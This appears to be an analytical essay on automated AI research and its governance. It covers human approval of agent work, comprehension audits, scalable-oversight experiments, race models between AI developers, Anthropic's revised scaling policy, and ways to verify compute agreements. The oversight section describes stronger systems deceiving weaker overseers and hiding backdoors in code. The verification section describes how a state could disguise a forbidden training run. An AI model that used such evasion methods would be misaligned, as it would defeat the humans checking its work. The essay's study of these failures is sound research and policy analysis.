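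Reviewers' comments per thousand lines also fell, to 46% of their earlier rate for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor came to submit 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying these figures suggests that the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly (2.8 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.8 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3). The calculation is rough because the figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it is consistent with reviewers paying as much attention as before and spreading it over much more code. Cleaner code could also attract fewer comments, so the decline doesn't prove that reviewers miss more.

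### Who chose, and from what

*Atria Dawn* (2026) gives a more encouraging picture of human decisions in one AI project, the development of a large language model by a team with contact addresses at Fudan University in Shanghai. The team analysed 769 task records from 56 participants, along with logs of what their agents did. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope.

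Agents proposed the method in almost 65% of cases, and people chose an agent's proposal in about the same proportion of their final decisions on method. For goals, agents made only 16.9% of the proposals. In 76% of tasks with a recorded difficulty, the work moved forward because a person helped, usually by adding context or diagnosing the problem.

The evidence that people controlled the goals is therefore fairly strong, at least by their own account, but the evidence that they controlled the methods is weaker. By the same measure, the analysts in Anthropic's trial made 100% of the final choices, although a coin flip largely determined what they chose. We would need to know how often the Atria Dawn researchers rejected poor proposals to tell whether they were exercising judgement. We know only from the records that people discarded 1% of the agents' main outputs, though they had more than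 half substantially revised.

Each human decision also came to cover more agent work. Between August 7 and September 4, 2026, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in a group of 22 participants. The team interprets this as each human judgement reaching further, not as agents becoming more independent. But it accepts that every decision now rests on more agent work than one person can inspect closely, and warns that people could become reviewers who can only say "yes". Many of its researchers had already let agents run without asking permission so that long jobs wouldn't stall. The team says the limits on what agents could do came from convenience, not from a deliberate decision about their authority.

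### What approval without understanding is worth

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", which is about right if approval is meant to check quality. Suppose that 10% of an agent's proposals are flawed. If a reviewer can't tell which ones and rejects one proposal in 20 on a hunch, 10% of those she approves will still be flawed. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the flawed proposals and 5% of the sound ones cuts that share to 2.3%. The first reviewer's approval also fails the tracing condition, since she can't answer for work she doesn't understand.

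Her approval may still have some value. Even if she can't follow the code, she can refuse a proposal because it costs too much or because the company has decided to slow down. Waiting for her approval also gives other people time to object.

People can sometimes check a result without understanding how anyone reached it. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that a person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote. But a computer verified the proof, so people only need to understand the statement that was proved and have good reason to trust the checking program.

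Little AI research can be checked by computer proof. Nobody can yet state "this training method leaves the model's values intact" in a form a computer could prove. Reviewers therefore have to judge much of the work themselves, which may become harder as they rely more on AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who learned without it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

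### Weaker overseers with AI help

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task, usually with help from other AI systems. One model might look for mistakes in another's work and report them to a person. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. This should work if spotting a bad argument is easier than finding the right answer alone. Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study explored a related approach.

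In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability widens between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game in which a stronger system tries to get past an overseer, and gave each side an Elo rating, as in chess. A 400-point gap normally means the stronger player wins about ten games out of eleven. They then estimated how a model's rating in each oversight game depends on its general ability.

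"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often nested oversight succeeds, where each trusted model checks the next, stronger one. When the overseen system was 400 Elo points above the overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of finding hidden enemies), 10.0% in a search for backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates were lower for stronger systems. The coding result is the most worrying for automated research, because reviewers would need to find hidden flaws in training code.

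Dividing the gap into smaller steps helps only up to a point. Suppose the total gap is 400 points, but the overseer gets a 400-point bonus at every step because deception is much easier to find than to hide.

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 88% | 37% |

With the bonus, two steps work better than one, but eight work worse. Without it, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Finding tasks and methods that favour the overseer therefore matters more than adding steps.

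In these games, the stronger system is always trying to deceive, so the results don't show how often oversight would fail with a well-meaning but fallible agent. The success rates are still far too low to rely on these methods alone against a misaligned agent. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier developer using such a protocol in its real work.

### Examining the researchers

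Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test the people responsible for the research instead of its output. Each audit would cover one contribution, such as a new dataset, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes with the team that directed the work and accepted its results. No single person would have to know everything, but for each important aspect, someone in the room would have to be able to answer questions.

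The team needs a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves, and why they made their decisions. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and their analysis. Auditors look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, so they give little notice of the meeting and discount anything the team learned afterwards.

The team can pass, fail, or pass on condition that it fills a gap by a deadline. The pause that follows a failure also covers internal use and ends only when the auditors confirm that somebody now understands the work. Repeated or critical failures can force the company to withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

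Auditors could detect a widespread loss of understanding with few audits. If a share f of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 99% chance, auditors would need 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if one in 20 would. They would therefore probably notice if a company no longer understood its own research, but they could easily miss a single unexamined change, even the most important one.

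No developer has tried the audits yet, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would have no binding consequences. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial could give good reasons for their choices, but the reasons had often come from the agent. A researcher might similarly pass an audit by repeating an explanation she had absorbed from an agent weeks earlier and now considered her own. Auditors could make this harder by asking her to make the best case for an option her team rejected, or to predict what would happen if a detail of the experiment changed.

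## Whether competing developers and states can hold back

A company that failed a comprehension audit might carry on even if it accepted that it should pause, because a rival could overtake it in the meantime. Governments face the same temptation. Its strength depends on what each side would gain by going ahead alone and how much it can find out about the others.

### A race in which caution costs speed

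*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of competitive pressure in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

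A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining parameter, µ, is how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

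Suppose two teams are competing, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and µ and e both equal 1. Both teams start at the same safety level s, so each has a 50% chance of winning.

- If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains about 0.01 × s.
- Its system also becomes one point more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.01 × 0.5.
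- The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5.

The race then ends in disaster half the time. Neither team has improved its chance of winning, since both cut by the same amount.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ ÷ (e × n), with a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, including the two cases where teams know more.

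| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by making its own system dangerous. But extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams make their systems dangerous under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one.

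More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can also do harm. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so a lead of 0.3 at maximum enmity (e = 1) gives only 30% safety. Frontier developers release models and publish test scores, so they are probably closer to full knowledge than to ignorance.

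Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, though a merger would also remove a check on any developer that abused its power. Their model has one race with one winner, and every team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are. Real companies compete for years, can respond to each other, and disagree about the danger. This disagreement could make the result worse than the model predicts, because the team least worried about the danger will take the most shortcuts.

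### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance problem

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In an assurance problem, each side prefers to be careful as long as the other is. The same race can be either, depending on the enmity between the teams. Suppose the two teams know nothing about capabilities, µ is still 1, and each can choose only full safety or 80% safety. A team that chooses 80% safety beats a fully safe rival 68% of the time. The table gives a team's average payoff.

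| Own safety | Rival's safety | Payoff if enmity is 1 | Payoff if enmity is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.544 | 0.672 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.320 | 0.538 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.400 | 0.560 |

When enmity is 1, the teams face a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting safety gives a team a higher payoff whether its rival chooses full safety (0.544 against 0.500) or also cuts it (0.400 against 0.320). When enmity is 0.6, they face an assurance problem, because a team does best by matching its rival. A team is then better off choosing full safety if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same.

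Trustworthy information about a rival's precautions is enough to solve the assurance problem. The prisoner's dilemma also requires some penalty for cheating. Suppose a team that catches its rival cheating responds by dropping to 80% safety itself. The cheating team gets 0.544 if it goes undetected and 0.400 if it is caught, compared with 0.500 for honesty, so cheating is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below about 31%. Fairly weak inspection could therefore be enough, provided the other side can respond before the race is over.

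Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a rival is keeping its promises without revealing how close it is to winning, because in the model, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger.

Many people at the leading companies describe their situation as an assurance problem. The signers of the July pacing letter wanted the means to slow down together. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, because it gains if its rivals slow down. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. A company's willingness to accept inspection is better evidence of its intentions than its statements.

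### A moratorium and a missile treaty

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread drug resistance or cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed to resume the work with safeguards matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as the danger seemed smaller.

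The moratorium placed little burden on researchers. It lasted about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and came before the biotechnology industry had products to protect. Researchers also relied on public funding and knew a good deal about each other's work. The moratorium did not restrain the Soviet government, which was secretly building a biological weapons programme while its scientists attended Asilomar. That programme came to use genetic engineering, although the Soviet Union had already signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspection.

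In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans checked what left the factory. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

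Holding back on AI would cost far more than the Asilomar moratorium did. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. Under the missile treaty, both countries gave up less than it might seem, because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Companies could similarly give up less under a limit on new AI models if they could keep selling their existing ones.

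AI development is harder to monitor than missile production. Inspectors can find a large data centre about as easily as a missile factory, but a chip training a forbidden model looks just like one serving customers. A single banned missile was enough to prove a violation, whereas states and developers could dispute whether AI progress had exceeded a permitted rate.

The number of participants is more encouraging, because a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, lead the field. That number is closer to the two parties of the missile treaty than to the many laboratories of 1974. But other companies are only months behind, so a long halt would have to include more of them every year.

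### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic offers the clearest test so far of whether an AI developer will hold back alone. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

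Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers.

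Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

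This is roughly how a player in an assurance problem would behave, but it doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or can't prove that it is careful. In the model, the leader takes the greatest risks when the race is close. The second condition is also hard to meet. If Anthropic had five such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of providing the evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

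One company's retreat from its safety commitments can encourage others to do the same. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any company's safety promises. Such distrust would make an agreement to hold back harder to reach, since each company has to believe the others' promises.

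On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and that the signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The organisers also say Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Critics point to the company's share filing, which, according to Mint, describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

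Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), but Amodei had long defended its strategy. He wants a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. He also says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission.

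Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next large training run. The delay is a real sacrifice that no law or agreement required, but a modest one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues during the delay, and Diario TI reports that Amodei presents such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

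Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and only a federal judge could have ordered the halt. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it would arguably make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed letting regulators block training as well as release, while leaving states free to go further.

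The signatories are right that Anthropic is racing. Their statement doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, and they single it out partly because it presents itself as the safety company. No one knows whether Anthropic would slow down much more if its rivals did, because no rival has yet offered to hold back in a way that Anthropic could verify.

### Checking that rivals comply

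In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to check both that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that nobody is secretly using large numbers of chips. They propose six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors outside them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. The three technical layers still need a good deal of research, though, and for now states could probably get around them.

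Inspectors would probably start by comparing manufacturers' chip sales records with the number of chips they find in declared data centres. This count can miss chips that have been resold or moved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that he "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped there. In December, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged that claim at a hearing, and Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Even a count accurate to within 1% could miss 100,000 chips if an agreement covered 10 million, and Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months to be large-scale use. Intelligence agencies and satellite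 images could help to find hidden sites.

Next, inspectors would visit the data centres, confirm the number and type of chips, and install sensors. If the declared work should draw 70 megawatts and the meter shows 100, the operator would have to explain the other 30. But a power meter can't show what the chips are calculating, and an operator could hide a forbidden run by overstating how much power its permitted work needs.

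Workload records are meant to fill that gap. Chips could log traces of their activity, or network taps could record the data passing between them. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a small trusted cluster and check that the results matched. They could do much of this without seeing either side's secrets. A determined state might still design code and data to make a forbidden run look permitted, or tamper with the chips during manufacture. Many older chips also lack the necessary features.

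Records also can't fully explain why a company is doing something. Evaluators embedded in the company could ask whether a training run is really safety research, or whether people still direct the agents' work. These evaluators aren't one of the six layers, but they resemble the inspectors at Votkinsk. They too see only the place they are assigned to, and a company can limit what they see even there.

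Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, so states could start them soon. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the project. If a secret project needs 300 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that somebody will. If AI agents do most of the work and 30 people are enough, that chance falls to 26%. Automated research therefore weakens one of the few checks available now.

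Several imperfect checks can together deter cheating. Three independent checks, each with a 15% chance of catching a violation in time, would have a combined chance of 39%, above the 31% needed in the earlier example. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can cause harm by exposing secrets or concentrating power. They suggest, for example, that several parties should have to approve any enforcement carried out through the chips.

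As training comes to need less computing power, checks that look for large numbers of chips become less effective, and so do caps on computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms. If the computing power needed fell 2.5-fold each year, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 640 after three years, and an agreement that covered only clusters of several thousand would miss it. Governments could lower the threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to visit many more sites, including some with no connection to frontier AI. Limits on the total computing power that a company uses for AI research might stay effective for longer, because running many AI agents takes many chips even if training each model does not.

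### What the law could stop

No American law in force limits how fast AI capabilities may grow. California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. These rules have gaps in how they cover internal use, and Chan and colleagues find that some also don't specify what companies must report about automated research. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model, but only in the European market, so a company could keep training and using it elsewhere.

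The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a voluntary accord, including internal and external safety audits, that the heads of leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that one of Trump's executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

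Three bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Main provisions | Power to slow or stop development |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models; no binding federal safety standards | Could stop a particular dangerous model |
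| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Could delay releases, with less effect on research using unreleased models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models before internal use | Could slow the growth of capabilities and prevent fully automated research |

Under the SAFE AI Act, a federal testing body called CAISI could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep specified levels of human oversight. The Act is the only one of the three bills that deals directly with the pace of automated research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if it became law in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's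 target date for an automated AI researcher.

A fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would stop development for a time. The Standard reports that it would bar anyone from training or modifying a system above a set level of computing power until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. Both versions of the bill are still in committee.

The next Congress will be more favourable to such laws. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but AP reports that Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

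An American law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. Baker and colleagues note that China's government earlier retreated from stricter proposals amid arguments that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. Its recent statements are more cautious. The news site ifeng reported that on November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither statement commits China to slow down, but both make it more plausible that its leaders see an assurance problem and would consider holding back if the United States could prove it was doing the same.

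A law would give Chinese officials better proof that American developers will hold back than a company policy would. Anthropic could withdraw its pause commitment by publishing a revised policy, whereas Congress would have to repeal a law in public. Each government would still need a way to confirm that the other was enforcing its law.
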